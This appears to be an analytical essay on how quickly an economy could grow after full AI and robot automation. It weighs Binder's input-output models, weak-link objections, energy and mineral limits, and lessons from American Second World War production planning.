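### Changing the methods

Binder expects growth to be faster than these figures, since companies designed the methods of 2017 around human workers and their wages. In a second set of calculations, he lets producers change their methods but still limits them to techniques that people have already used somewhere. His central estimate is a growth rate between 1 and 2 a year, which means a doubling every four to eight months.

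He is most confident about removing things that exist only because people work in the economy, such as offices, driver's cabs and payroll departments. With the fastest construction times he considers realistic, this change alone gives a doubling time of about nine and a half months. He then adds three less certain changes. Managers could run every plant more like the best ones. Builders could make cheaper equipment that wears out sooner, because a machine that lasts 30 years has little advantage in an economy that doubles every year. Producers could use more workers and less machinery, since robot labor would cost perhaps 8% of a human wage. Together, the four changes bring the doubling time down to about six and a half months.

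Binder finds that the American economy's von Neumann rate has more than halved since 1947 because companies replaced workers with expensive machines, which made sense when workers were scarce. An economy with cheap robots might be better off with a 1947 steel mill that has 50 workers than with a modern one that has five and much more equipment. When Binder makes methods from five different years available in his model and adds most of the other changes, output doubles in less than five months. But goods have changed since 1947, and some of his comparisons rely on prices adjusted for inflation, so this is the least secure of his results.

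Delays also become more important as growth speeds up. If *r* is the growth rate without delays and *L* is the average delay in years, a simple one-industry version gives:

*g* = *r* × e^(−*g* × *L*)

With a six-month delay and *r* = 0.79, the growth rate *g* is 0.59. If factories produced twice as much from the same equipment, *r* would double to 1.58, but *g* would rise only to 0.97. Growth would increase by about two-thirds rather than doubling because each new factory would still involve a six-month delay.

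### Tasks that machines can't do

All these results assume that AI and robots do every job in the supply chain. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, argue that the last few tasks could be "weak links" that hold back everything else. In their model, every task is essential, and more of one makes up only poorly for less of another. They measure this with the elasticity of substitution, *σ*, which is 0 if producers need all tasks in fixed proportions and 0.3 in their main estimates. At 0.3, if machines could do all of today's human cognitive work without limit, GDP would rise by less than 20%.

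They also consider what would happen if 5% of tasks never became automated while machines did unlimited amounts of the other 95%:

increase in output = 20^(*σ* ÷ (1 − *σ*)) = 3.6 times when *σ* = 0.3

Binder looks at nearly the same case and gets a much larger number. He argues that if people still had to do one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 could move to it, so production could grow 20-fold before workers ran short. He expects that engineers would probably have automated the remaining tasks by then.

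Most of the gap comes from what the freed workers do. The formula gives a 3.6-fold increase if people do no more of the remaining work than before. If all the freed workers moved to that work and were equally good at it, each remaining task would have 20 times as many people, and Jones and Tonetti's model would give a 72-fold increase (20 × 3.6). The model gives Binder's 20-fold figure when *σ* is 0. So he is cautious about how well one task can replace another but optimistic about how easily people can change jobs.

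Binder counts only the tasks that people do now, whereas Jones and Tonetti count all tasks and estimate that machines already did 81% of them in 2023. Five percent of all tasks is therefore about a quarter of what people do today. If that much work could not be automated, then by Binder's reasoning his economy could grow only about fourfold, which would take about two and a half years at 1.2 years per doubling.

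It also depends on which tasks are left. Jones and Tonetti's examples include running a kindergarten class, caring for a patient with dementia, playing professional sports and rewiring a renovated building. Only the last has much to do with building factories. Binder can fairly reply that an economy could multiply its steel and machinery without automating kindergartens, even if GDP grew much more slowly because people spend a lot on services. The objection is stronger if the remaining tasks are concentrated in one essential industry. Even if only one task in 20 were left on average, chip factories might need 20 times as many experienced process engineers. Millions of former truck drivers and accountants would be available, but training them might take years.

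Jones and Tonetti agree that growth would become explosive if machines eventually did everything. They differ from Binder mainly on how soon this could happen. If automation continues as in the past, growth in their model reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy automates as quickly as the computer industry has, growth passes 6% by 2030 and the model breaks down around 2060, when incomes become infinite. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, also concludes that faster growth requires automating the vast majority of weak links.

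Their forecast rests on weak data. They asked ChatGPT's Deep Research to estimate how many tasks producers had automated in each period, and describe this as a "heroic measurement". Past automation is also a poor guide to AI that could learn most remaining jobs at about the same time. Bayesian Investor makes a similar criticism in *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026). He thinks automation will happen sooner, so he expects growth of at least 30% by 2040, compared with 13% in the fastest scenario that Jones considers. Neither side can yet show which tasks will be automated last or how long that will take.

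### Energy and minerals

A growing economy also needs raw materials. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* includes the objection that GDP can't grow 30-fold because the world doesn't have enough of the resources it now uses. This is clearly right for oil. *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that people have already extracted about half of all recoverable oil, and that the remaining 1.5 trillion barrels or so could build roughly one more economy of today's size. An economy five times as large as today's would need at least 2.5 trillion barrels. Natural gas would last longer and coal much longer, but burning that much coal would be catastrophic for the climate.

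An automated economy would therefore probably have to switch to electricity. Binder estimates that, with plants staffed around the clock, output would double in about 1.5 years using solar power with four hours of battery storage at projected 2030 costs, and in 1.4 years using nuclear power. Four hours of storage is too little for a reliable supply, so the solar estimate is optimistic. Both are slower than the 1.0 years in the second row of the table, which is supposed to allow for replacing fossil fuels. If delays slowed the solar economy by the same proportion, it would double about every 1.8 years, before accounting for consumption.

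Metals are less of a problem. Mining is only about 1% of output, so even large cost increases have a small effect on the total. Copper is the most serious case among metals used in bulk. The average grade of copper ore has fallen from about 2% in 1900 to 0.5%, so miners have to process more rock for each ton of copper. Binder estimates that in an economy ten times today's size, each ton would require 3.3 times as much mining equipment. Manufacturers could replace much of the copper with aluminum, which is abundant, but motors and cables would be somewhat larger.

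Binder's estimates for minerals stop at ten times today's economy, so they don't fully answer an objection about 30-fold growth, which takes about five doublings. Except for oil, known deposits and today's methods look sufficient for the first three doublings. The last two would require better substitutes, or mining poorer ores or the ocean floor.

### Possible or likely?

Vasco Grilo, who reposted Moorhouse's interview *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026) with Binder, thinks Binder's analyses show that an industrial explosion is possible but give very little evidence about how likely it is. This seems right about the calculation, which assumes full automation to derive the von Neumann rate from the tables. The tables contain no evidence about when or whether full automation will happen.

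Binder partly accepts this. In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, he writes that economists who predict slow growth are implicitly predicting that full automation won't happen, and that they may be right. But given his result, skeptics can't simply say that factories reproduce too slowly for output to double in a year or two. They have to name something the calculation leaves out or gets wrong, such as a task robots can't do, computing that costs far more than assumed, or a decision by governments or owners not to build.

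The calculation also leaves out how hard it is to coordinate the growth of 400 industries at once. In the model, every plant is built in the right place and gets its inputs on time. Wartime planners couldn't manage this even with great authority, as their missed munitions schedules showed. AI planners might do much better, but an economy that wasted a third of its new capital would grow about a third more slowly, and the slowdown would be larger once wear and tear is included.

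### Comparing the rates with wartime production

Binder's economy would double in 1.2 years with plants running as they do now. That rate applies to all the industries that a growing economy needs, including the ones that supply the others, so it should be compared with GDP growth. Even the slowest figure in the table, a doubling every three years, means growth of 26% a year. America's wartime GDP growth peaked at 18.9%, and the best years in South Korea and China were about 15%. One industry, American aircraft, did grow faster than Binder's economy would, with output by weight doubling every nine months between 1940 and 1944.

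The two kinds of growth would also slow for different reasons. By 1944, aircraft output by weight was taking almost two years to double. A shortage of workers would not slow Binder's economy, which could keep growing at the same rate until it reached some other limit. At 0.56 a year, it would grow tenfold in about four years, by which time it would have used up most of the cheap oil and be mining much poorer copper ore.

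If full automation arrived, past growth rates for whole economies would therefore be a poor ceiling. They would not necessarily be a floor either, because wartime growth included the waste and delay of a real economy, while a von Neumann rate is a maximum. The von Neumann rate also applies only once the economy has the right mix of industries. Machinery would have to grow from 1.1% of American output to about 17%, and Binder expects overall production to take several years to double during that change.

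## How quickly could existing factories and workers be redirected?

During the Second World War, the United States redirected its industry mainly by putting idle people to work in new plants that the government paid for. It converted fewer existing factories than people usually think. A newly automated economy would also start with factories suited to other products. In Binder's model of this transition, electricity output takes about four or five years to double.

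### Idle workers and early orders

According to *Industrial Mobilization*, five million Americans were still unemployed at the end of 1941, more than twice the aircraft industry's peak workforce. The War Production Board counted about 49 million employed civilians that year, so roughly 9% of the civilian workforce was unemployed. Germany had already put its unemployed to work building arms and infrastructure, which is part of the reason its munitions output grew much more slowly than America's after 1940.

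But American aircraft makers ran short of factories and machine tools first, then of materials, and only later of workers. Robots could have eased the labor shortage, but they would have done little about the earlier shortages unless they could also have built factories and machine tools.

Those factories began expanding well before the United States entered the war. By 1940 Britain and France had ordered more than 6,000 American planes and put $72 million into American aircraft plants. The engine maker Pratt & Whitney used French money to double its floor space. North American Aviation, which made trainers for Britain, grew from 150 employees in 1935 to 3,400 in 1939 and 23,000 by the time of the attack on Pearl Harbor.

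This early growth makes it hard to say how long the ramp took. Monthly aircraft output peaked 27 months after Pearl Harbor but nearly six years after Britain's first large order in 1938. An estimate of how fast AI could expand an industry that has not yet begun to grow should use the longer period, or at least count from May 1940, when Roosevelt asked for 50,000 planes a year.

Banks were reluctant to lend for new plants that the industry might need for only a few years. In the 100 days after Roosevelt's request, the armed forces ordered just 343 planes. The government then financed most of the expansion itself, much of it through a public lender called the Defense Plant Corporation, and hired companies to run the plants. By the end of the war, the government owned about 90% of the country's aircraft-making capacity.

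### Were car factories converted to aircraft?

American car companies roughly did switch to making planes during the Second World War, but mostly not in the buildings or with the machines they had used for cars. Established aircraft makers did most of the final assembly. Ford was the only company from outside the aircraft industry to build complete planes in large numbers, finishing 6,792. *The Production Record* counts almost 300,000 military planes from July 1940 to August 1945, so Ford's share was a little over 2% by number, though higher by weight because its planes were heavy bombers.

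Car companies contributed far more to engines and parts. They built over half of the roughly 800,000 aircraft engines the country produced during the war. But even here they could reuse little of their equipment. When Ford prepared to make Pratt & Whitney engines at its Rouge complex, its existing tools covered only about a tenth of what the job required. An aircraft engine weighed one or two pounds per horsepower, compared with about seven for a car engine, and ran much closer to its maximum power, so its parts needed much more precise machining.

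The car companies could transfer their skill in mass production. Their engineers knew how to divide a complicated job into simple steps, and their managers and suppliers were used to high volumes. When the government stopped civilian car production in early 1942, workers and floor space also became available.

This weakens the precedent Todd and Shulman use when they imagine turning car plants into robot plants. The war is good evidence that car companies can learn to make a very different product within a few years, but not that their existing machines can make it. Switching to robots may be easier than switching to aircraft engines was because, as Binder notes, a humanoid uses broadly the same kinds of parts as a car, including motors, batteries and electronics. Even so, someone would have to check how much of a car plant's equipment could make robot joints before counting the plant's full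 capacity towards robot production.

### Willow Run, from groundbreaking to full rate

Ford built its bombers in a new plant on a new site at Willow Run, Michigan. According to Sherman's history of the plant in a local newspaper, Ford broke ground on April 18, 1941. Steel for the roof arrived two weeks later, and nearly 1,000 people worked around the clock to design the tooling. Ford dedicated the plant in June, nine days before pouring the concrete floor, and began production in November.

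The plant then took more than two years to reach full speed. The Henry Ford's *Willow Run Bomber Plant*, a museum history, says workers built 453 bombers in 468 hours in April 1944. The museum's page on *6,000th B-24 Bomber at Ford Motor Company Willow Run Plant* says the plant had reached that pace by March. Either date is almost three years after groundbreaking, and Ford had put up the building and started production in the first seven months. If AI had halved those seven months without changing anything else, Ford would have reached full rate about three and a half months sooner.

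Critics called the plant "Will it Run." Much of the trouble came from the government's repeated changes to the plane's design. Ford's methods depended on a fixed design, so every change required slow and expensive alterations to the assembly line. Senator Harry Truman, who led an investigation into waste in war production, visited in April 1942 and February 1943 and was unimpressed by this explanation.

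The famous rate of a bomber an hour also counts only working hours. The plant ran two nine-hour shifts, six days a week, so over all of April it averaged a bomber about every 95 minutes. Running around the clock at the same hourly rate, it would have built almost 700 that month, about 50% more. In September 1944 Ford was planning for 650 a month when the government sharply cut its order, so the plant's actual output doesn't show its maximum.

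### Who and what is idle today?

The United States now has proportionately fewer unemployed people to draw on. Its unemployment rate was a little over 4% in 2025, less than half the share at the end of 1941. China's car industry has more obvious spare capacity, because companies there built plants faster than sales grew.

Neither country would need much spare capacity to build a first wave of robots. By Denain and Rivière's floor-space estimates, plants that could build nine million cars a year, a tenth of world output, could build about eight million humanoids instead. That is within the range they consider plausible for 2030 if demand surged. They estimate that assembling ten million humanoids would take up to 120,000 workers, less than 0.1% of the American labor force. Gearboxes would be harder to find than floor space or workers, and converting car plants would not supply them.

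Expanding the whole economy would strain a much wider range of industries. Binder expects investors to outbid everyone else for machinery and construction workers, so the prices of physical goods would rise at first. Higher prices would make it worthwhile to use idle factory capacity, and more people might work in factories while the boom lasted. But spare capacity can give only a one-time boost. If plants were running at 80% of capacity, running them fully would raise output by a quarter. After that, someone would have to build more plants.

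### A simple model of the transition

Binder separates the speed of a mature automated economy from the time needed to reach it. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* starts with investors who build a group of fully automated factories inside an ordinary economy. The factories reinvest everything they produce and also receive part of the outside economy's output:

d*K* ÷ d*t* = *rK* + *sY*

*K* is the automated group's capital, and *r* is the rate at which that capital could grow by reinvesting its own output. *Y* is the outside economy's annual output, which Binder treats as constant, and *s* is the share of it that investors divert to the automated group. If the group starts with nothing, its capital after *t* years is:

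*K* = (*sY* ÷ *r*) × (e^(*rt*) − 1)

Total output has doubled once the automated group produces as much as the original economy. If each dollar of annual output requires *k* dollars of capital, this happens when *K* = *kY*:

doubling time = ln(1 + *rk* ÷ *s*) ÷ *r*

The self-reproduction rate calculated earlier from American input-output tables gives *r* = 0.56. About 13% of American output goes into structures, equipment and housing, so Binder uses 0.13 as a rough upper limit for *s*. With three dollars of capital per dollar of annual output, a common figure for a rich country, the doubling time is 4.7 years, compared with Binder's own answer of about five. It would be 4.0 years with two dollars of capital and 5.2 years with four.

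The doubling time depends much more on *r* than on *s*. Halving *r* lengthens it from 4.7 years to 7.2. Cutting *s* to 0.1% of GDP, less than a hundredth of the original figure, lengthens it only to about 13 years, or about 12 in Binder's estimate. A small group of investors could therefore start the process without redirecting a whole country's savings, although it would take much longer.

Treating the outside economy as constant is optimistic, because most investment today replaces worn-out buildings and machines. If investors diverted all of it, the outside economy would slowly shrink. If half of the 13% still had to be spent on replacing worn-out capital, the doubling time would be about 5.9 years.

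### Why electricity takes longest

The full model divides the American economy into 71 industries and lets an imagined planner choose where to invest, as long as consumption and foreign trade stay at today's levels. Binder doesn't need to know exactly what the planner ultimately wants, because the turnpike theorem shows that the fastest way to reach almost any production goal over a long enough period is to shift first to the mix of industries that grows fastest, then switch to the desired goods near the end. The name comes from the similar choice to take a highway for most of a long drive, even if it isn't the most direct route.

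Machinery and primary metals double within months because their output is small and the planner can multiply it by moving resources from elsewhere. Electricity is already a large industry with little slack, so increasing its output requires new power stations, which tie up a lot of capital.

Binder treats utilities, which include electricity, as the best single measure of the economy's size because every industry uses energy. The table gives the number of years from the start of full automation to each successive doubling. These figures include the cost of robots and computing but not construction delays.

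| Utilities output | Plants run as now | Plants run around the clock |
|---|---|---|
| 2x today's | 4.3 | 2.4 |
| 4x | 6.2 | 3.8 |
| 8x | 7.7 | 4.9 |

If plants run as they do now, the first doubling takes more than twice as long as the third. By the third doubling, the economy has nearly the right mix of industries and grows almost at its maximum rate.

Running equipment for longer hours would speed up the first doubling much more than free labor would. If robots and computing cost nothing, the first doubling would take 4.1 years instead of 4.3. Running all equipment around the clock would cut it to 2.4 years. The largest unused capacity in a modern economy may therefore be the nights and weekends when its machines are idle. People could staff some of those hours today, but robots could do so without drawing workers from other industries.

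Robots are not a major constraint in the model. Their number passes 20 million around year four and reaches hundreds of millions by year eight if plants run around the clock. Binder finds these numbers broadly compatible at first with Denain and Rivière's production estimates, allowing for some delay while the first robot factories open.

### Delays and saving

*The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* assumes an average delay of six months between paying for a building and using it, and about five weeks for equipment. This lengthens the time utilities take to first double from 2.4 years to about four. The next table shows the combined effect of saving and delays when plants run around the clock. Each cell gives the years to the first and second doublings.

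| Maximum share of output saved | No delay | Half-year delay | One-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.6, then 4.5 | 4.3, then 6.6 | 5.8, then 8.4 |
| 30% | 3.8, then 6.6 | 5.3, then 8.5 | 6.7, then more than 10 |

Binder considers four to five years most plausible for the first doubling, which already assumes fairly fast construction. Denain and Rivière consider a two-year build normal in most Western countries, and that amounts to an average delay of about one year. If robots didn't speed up construction, the right-hand column would be a better guide for the United States, and electricity would take about six or seven years to double. The half-year column is closer to the fastest Chinese projects or to builders who work around the clock.

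Setting a different delay for each industry has little effect on growth after the transition. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* calculates a long-run growth rate of 0.68 a year this way, compared with 0.63 with one delay for buildings and another for equipment.

Saving more speeds up growth only until saving reaches about 70% of output, because beyond that the industries that make machines and buildings can't expand any faster. If people's consumption stayed at today's level, the economy would be saving more than 60% of its output by the second year and almost 90% by the fourth. Binder doubts that people in any real economy would accept flat consumption for that long. The United States did hold consumer spending roughly flat from 1941 to 1944, but its economy was growing much more slowly by the end, and people could expect the restrictions to finish with the war.

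### Would scrapping help?

The American economy has about $50 trillion of buildings, equipment and other fixed assets, so a planner might try to reuse some of them. Binder lets the planner demolish buildings and machines and recover part of their value for new investment. Even if the planner recovers an unrealistically high share, utilities double only a few months sooner.

Most existing capital is already used to make things that people need, and much of the excess is housing, which can't be used to build factories. Postponing purchases of cars, appliances and other durable goods hardly helps either, because they make up less than 2% of consumption.

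This result is consistent with the wartime experience. Stopping car production freed workers and floor space, which made a large difference to tank and aircraft engine production because those industries were small compared with the capacity they could take over. Robot production could benefit in the same way, but converting car plants to make robots would not add any power stations.

### Machines that can't switch jobs

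The model may still overstate how easily production can change. It treats each of its 71 industries' output as a single good, so a dollar of farm machinery can become a dollar of gearbox-making machines without any retooling. Ford's experience suggests this is too optimistic, since the car tools at its Rouge plant covered only a tenth of the work on aircraft engines.

A commenter on *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* raised a similar worry about advanced computer chips, which require very complex equipment with long lead times. Binder replied that he was skeptical but hadn't investigated it in detail, and that such a bottleneck might be hidden inside a larger industry. The danger would be smaller if robots could use simpler chips, which other plants can make. A more detailed model of the transition could test this, but Binder found the calculation too slow with the 398 industries he used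 for long-run growth.

Two other simplifications have opposite effects on the model's timeline. The model assumes that full automation already works and investors are ready to act, which leaves out time that a real transition would need. It also starts with roughly today's American economy, although companies might have built many more power stations and machine-tool plants by the time AI could do every job.

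### Slower than the war at first

The simple model also shows how an automated economy could grow slowly at first and still overtake the wartime record. The table again assumes a 13% share of output diverted, three dollars of capital per dollar of annual output, and *r* = 0.56. It compares the model's annual multipliers with those for the United States from 1940 to 1944.

| Year | Economy in the simple model | American GDP in the war | American military planes in the war |
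|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.06 | 1.09 | 2.8 |
| 2 | 1.10 | 1.18 | 3.2 |
| 3 | 1.15 | 1.19 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 1.23 | 1.17 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 1.33 | 1.08 | 1.1 |

For the first three years, the automated economy grows more slowly than wartime America. Its growth rate passes the fastest wartime GDP growth in the fourth year and that of aircraft output, which was slowing, in the fifth. Its multiplier keeps rising toward 1.75, which is well below the aircraft industry's in its best year but far above any that a large economy has reached.

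Growth starts faster in the full model. With 50% saving and a half-year delay, the first doubling of utilities implies average growth of about 17% a year, close to the wartime GDP peak, and the second doubling implies about 35%. Disappointing growth in the first two or three years after full automation would therefore be weak evidence that growth would stay slow. Forecasters could also infer little about the whole economy from rapid growth in robot production until electricity output began to speed up too.

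## Would abundant AI planning and engineering remove coordination problems?

Binder's model of the transition relies on an imagined planner who knows what every industry needs and whom everyone obeys. The officials who ran American war production in 1942 lacked both that knowledge and that authority. They ordered far more than the country could make, and the armed forces took about eight months to accept a warning from the government's economists. AI could have produced the warning sooner, but slow calculation caused little of the eight-month delay.

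### How urgent orders lost their meaning

From the summer of 1940, the government gave urgent military orders a priority rating. Manufacturers had to fill orders with higher ratings first, so a steel mill would supply a tank maker before a toaster maker. The early ratings ran from A to C, and each letter had ten numbered grades.

Nothing limited how many orders could have the top rating. Officials who gave a contract a lower rating risked blame if the work was late, and contractors could pass their ratings on to suppliers. *The Paradox of Planning* (Landon-Lane and Rockoff, 1996) describes the result as priorities inflation. By November 1941 so many orders were rated A-1 that officials split the grade into ten, from A-1-a to A-1-j, and later added ratings above it. A rating became known as a "hunting license" because it let a company look for steel but did not guarantee that any was left.

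The problem grew much worse after Pearl Harbor. In the first half of 1942 the military and other government buyers placed over $100 billion of contracts, more than the whole economy had produced in its best earlier year. *Defensive War*, part of the government's official history, describes how the Navy took aluminum from aircraft makers while pipeline projects took steel from shipbuilders. Locomotive plants switched to making tanks when the country needed locomotives more, which the officials ordering the tanks didn't know. The government also paid for factories it could not supply with workers or materials. By June manufacturers were sending Washington as many as 130,000 priority applications a week.

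The War Production Board first tried to replace the ratings with the Production Requirements Plan, which it made compulsory for metal-using industries in mid-1942. Each manufacturer reported its orders, stocks and needs, and the Board told it how much metal it could buy. Critics objected that many manufacturers didn't know which metals went into which urgent products, and that makers of parts seldom knew where their parts would end up.

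### The feasibility dispute

Meanwhile, economists at the Board were estimating how much the country could produce in total. According to the Civilian Production Administration's *Minutes of the Planning Committee of the War Production Board* (1946), the committee's chairman, Robert Nathan, presented an estimate of the limit at its first meeting on February 20, 1942: $40 billion of munitions and war construction that year and $60 billion in 1943. Plans for 1942 had risen from $35 billion to $47 billion since December. *Full Tide of War*, a later part of the official history, puts the plans as they stood in January at about $60 billion.

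The estimate was good. American industry produced roughly $44 billion, about 10% more than predicted. According to *The size of the U.S. armed forces during World War II* (2001), Nathan and the economist Simon Kuznets based their case on national output and the size of the labor force. These totals were enough to show that the plans were impossible, so they did not need to trace every valve and bearing.

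The committee formally warned of the problem on March 17. The Army's supply program for 1942 fell from $62 billion in February to $38 billion by the end of May, then rose to $40 billion in September. On October 6 Nathan told the Board that the plans for 1943, then $115 billion, were also impossible. According to HistoryNet, the military argued with the Board's civilians for two weeks before conceding that its targets "ought not be far in front of estimated maximum production." On November 12 the Army cut its 1942 program to $31 billion, about what industry delivered.

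The military had some reason to distrust cautious economists, since Roosevelt's 1940 aircraft target had also seemed far-fetched. But in 1940 the country still had idle workers and plants. By the autumn of 1942 it had little slack left, so an ambitious target for one weapon took materials from another. Aircraft planners recommended a target of 125,000 planes for 1943 even though they had calculated that factories could build at most 112,000. The factories delivered fewer than 86,000.

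### The Controlled Materials Plan

On November 2, 1942, the War Production Board announced a simpler way to ration metal. Its *Controlled Materials Plan* (1942) covered carbon and alloy steel, copper and aluminum. Each government agency that needed these metals estimated how much it would use. The Board compared the requests with the expected supply and gave each agency a fixed allotment. The agency divided its allotment among its main contractors, who passed shares on to their suppliers along with their orders. A mill would accept an order only if it came with an allotment number.

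Unlike a priority rating, an allotment stated a quantity. In the last quarter of 1943, agencies asked for 19.6 million tons of carbon steel. The Board allotted them 16.7 million, slightly more than the 15.4 million it expected mills to produce. Agencies then had to cut their programs to fit, which also reduced their demand for labor and for materials outside the plan.

The new system began on a trial basis in April 1943 and became compulsory in July. Landon-Lane and Rockoff suggest that much of the delay came from difficulty finding people who understood materials control and would move to Washington. Ferdinand Eberstadt, the banker who designed the plan, lost his job in February after a struggle within the Board.

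| Problem | Evident by | Main remedy in force | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priority ratings lose meaning | November 1941 | July 1943, when metal allotments became compulsory | 20 months |
| Targets exceed capacity | March 1942 | November 1942, when the Army cut its program | 8 months |
| Urgent programs compete for parts | Summer 1942 | February 1943, when the Board began scheduling critical parts more widely | About 8 months |

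Landon-Lane and Rockoff argue that the Controlled Materials Plan, which many historians credit with the success of American war production, came too late to explain it. Munitions output had already reached 86% of its wartime peak when the plan became compulsory, and copper production had peaked the month before. Agencies also left part of their allotments unused, which suggests that metal was no longer very scarce. Landon-Lane and Rockoff tested whether munitions output grew faster under the plan and found no statistically significant effect.

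They attribute the slow start simply to the time it takes to build factories and weapons. They compare the expansion to the California gold rush, with companies and workers hurrying to take advantage of the government's generous terms. If they are right, better central planning would have done less to speed up the war effort than the usual account implies.

Their evidence is strong against giving the plan most of the credit, but weaker against crediting the earlier cuts to military programs in late 1942. Even so, ammunition was the only main category of munitions whose output began to grow faster in 1943. The cuts may have helped mainly by improving the mix of output, which an index of total munitions could miss because it can keep rising while half-finished ships wait for valves.

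### Calculation, information, agreement and materials

The Board's attempt to schedule parts shows where AI could have helped most. An urgent ship might have all its steel and still wait for a motor, because the motor factory was filling an earlier order for a ship that wouldn't be launched for another year. In June 1943 the Board asked companies to trace each critical part through the chain of suppliers to the final product. It made this tracing compulsory for some parts in September, but abandoned most of it in February 1944 because the paperwork took too long. The problem was largely that people couldn't do the calculations fast enough. Software could now match millions of orders with delivery dates, and AI systems could read the contracts and correct the schedule whenever a supplier fell behind.

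Calculation can't replace missing facts, however. In January 1943 the U.S. Naval Institute's *Raw Materials Distribution* reported that nobody had yet found a way to determine how much material war production required. AI would help here too, since it could estimate the copper in a radio from the engineering drawings, or notice that two suppliers were describing the same part differently. Modern companies also keep far better records than those of 1942. But someone must still give the AI access to those records, and a company may not want its rivals to know its stocks or orders.

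People also had reasons to give false information. The office that allocated aluminum parts to aircraft makers seems to have overstated its needs to get a larger share. Landon-Lane and Rockoff report that it took two quarters to bring its stated requirements into line with actual production. A robot maker that feared a shortage of gearboxes would have a similar reason to order too many. AI could detect some exaggeration by comparing requests with designs and past use, but the robot maker's own AI could also make its exaggeration more convincing.

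Getting the agencies to agree was harder than estimating what was feasible. The Army, the Navy and the shipping authorities each believed that their own program was the most urgent. Two powerful vice chairmen of the Board, Eberstadt for materials and Charles Wilson for production schedules, both wanted control of the same industry divisions. Better forecasts might have shortened these arguments by showing what each side would lose under a given plan. But Nathan's estimate was available in February, and the military didn't accept its implications until the autumn. The people who owned or commanded the AI systems in a robot boom could have similar disputes, unless a government or a very large company had the authority to settle them.

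Materials were the remaining shortage, and AI engineering might have relieved some of it. A report to the planning committee found that 73% of the steel used to make 22 types of aircraft engine ended up as waste. If engineers had reduced this to 60%, the same steel would have made almost 50% more engines. But companies making identical engines wasted similar amounts, so copying the best one would have saved little. Engineers would probably have needed new ways to shape the metal, and toolmakers would have needed time to build the equipment.

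These four shortages also affected one another. Better calculation is most valuable when the facts are reliable and someone can act on the result. It can find the best use for a scarce gearbox today, but making many more gearboxes still takes machine tools and steel.

### How much time could faster thinking save?

Even if AI solved a planning problem instantly, builders would still have to do the physical work. Let *c* be the share of a project's time during which everyone is waiting for someone to design, calculate or decide something. Infinitely fast thinking would eliminate only that share, so it would speed up the project by a factor of at most 1 ÷ (1 − *c*).

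Only thinking on the critical path counts towards *c*. The critical path is the longest chain of steps that must follow one another. If engineers design a factory's canteen while crews pour its foundations, finishing the canteen drawings earlier does not make the factory open sooner.

The example below is a two-year factory project, about the minimum Denain and Rivière expect in most Western countries. Its stages are illustrative, not measured, and for simplicity they run one after another.

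| Stage | Total months | Months of thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Design and engineering | 4 | 3.5 |
| Permits and contracts | 4 | 1.5 |
| Ordering equipment and waiting for it | 5 | 0.5 |
| Construction | 6 | 1 |
| Installing equipment | 3 | 0.5 |
| Testing and correcting the line | 2 | 1 |
| Total | 24 | 8 |

Thinking takes eight of the 24 months, so *c* is one-third and the largest speed-up is 1.5, which would open the factory after 16 months. Thinking ten times faster would open it after 16.8 months, so making the AI even faster would save less than another month.

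A good planner could save more by changing the order of the work. If the AI ordered the equipment early enough for all 4.5 months of waiting to overlap with construction, the project would take 11.5 months, for a total speed-up of about 2.1. Better thinking could also prevent physical rework. The formula doesn't include either benefit, because it assumes that the remaining steps take as long as before and stay in the same order.

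AI 2027 uses a fivefold speed-up, which would require the factory to open in less than five months. Even if AI removed all the thinking time and the wait for equipment overlapped with other work, builders would have to do the remaining work about 2.4 times faster. Robots might manage that by working through the night, but much of the speed-up would then come from their labor rather than from AI planning and engineering.

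The possible gain from AI planning also depends on how well people already plan. Ford overlapped design and construction at Willow Run, so a forecaster who multiplies the speed of the best wartime ramps by the improvement AI makes to a typical modern factory would count some savings twice.

### What AI has sped up so far

Carmakers already use simulation to shorten parts of factory planning. BMW announced in June 2025, in *BMW Group scales Virtual Factory*, that checking whether a new car would fit through its production lines now took three days, down from almost four weeks. The company expected its virtual factories to cut production planning costs by up to 30%. Much of the gain comes from detailed digital models of its plants, which AI tools can then use. These are BMW's own figures, and they cover only one check and the cost of planning, so they don't show how much sooner a new factory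 would open.

Software provides better evidence of what happens when AI speeds up one part of a job. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found increases of up to 180% in coding activity but only 30% in software releases, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026). Downloads did not rise to match. Programmers still had to decide what to build, check that it worked and put the pieces together, and users did not automatically want more software.

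If coding became 2.8 times as fast and releases only 1.3 times as frequent, the formula implies that coding originally took about 36% of the time and other work took the rest. This is only a rough analogy, because the study measured activity instead of time, and the 2.8 figure comes from the largest increase, 180%. Still, software should be an easy case for AI, because nobody has to wait for concrete to set or a gearbox to arrive.

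### Could AI-directed workers produce ten times as much?

Forethought expects much larger gains from AI than the factory example suggests, because its estimate concerns how much a workplace produces once it is running. Davidson and Hadshar multiply three effects:

2 (better workers) × 3 (better-run firms) × 2 (more manual workers) = 12, or about 10

For workers, Davidson and Hadshar use studies of how much output varies between people doing the same job. These suggest that a worker three standard deviations above the mean, roughly the best in 700, produces 1.5 to 2 times the average. To get the full gain, AI advice would have to make the average worker that productive. Some of the difference may come from strength, dexterity or long practice, which instructions through an earpiece can't quickly supply. But they point out that even the best human workers may be well below what is physically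 possible.

The threefold gain for firms looks less secure. Davidson and Hadshar's sources imply that raising the average firm by two standard deviations would increase its productivity by 1.7 to 3.7 times. They use two standard deviations instead of three because AI advice would improve a firm's physical equipment less. Syverson's *What Determines Productivity?* (2011) reports that in a typical American manufacturing industry, a plant at the 90th percentile produces almost twice as much from the same inputs as one at the 10th. If productivity follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, a plant two standard deviations above the average would be only about 1.7 times as productive as the average, which is at the bottom of Davidson and Hadshar's range.

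Syverson also cites gaps of more than five to one in China and India, where a threefold gain would be more plausible. But part of any measured gap may have causes other than management. Most studies measure output by revenue, so a firm that can charge higher prices looks more productive even if it makes no more goods. Good firms also tend to hire and train good workers, so multiplying the worker and firm effects may count some of the gain twice.

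*Does Management Matter?* (Bloom, Eifert, Mahajan and colleagues, 2013) reports a more direct test, a field experiment in which consultants advised large textile firms near Mumbai. Treatment plants received a month of diagnosis and four months of help with 38 management practices, such as recording defects, maintaining machines and tracking stock. Control plants received only the diagnosis. The full program raised productivity by 17% in the first year.

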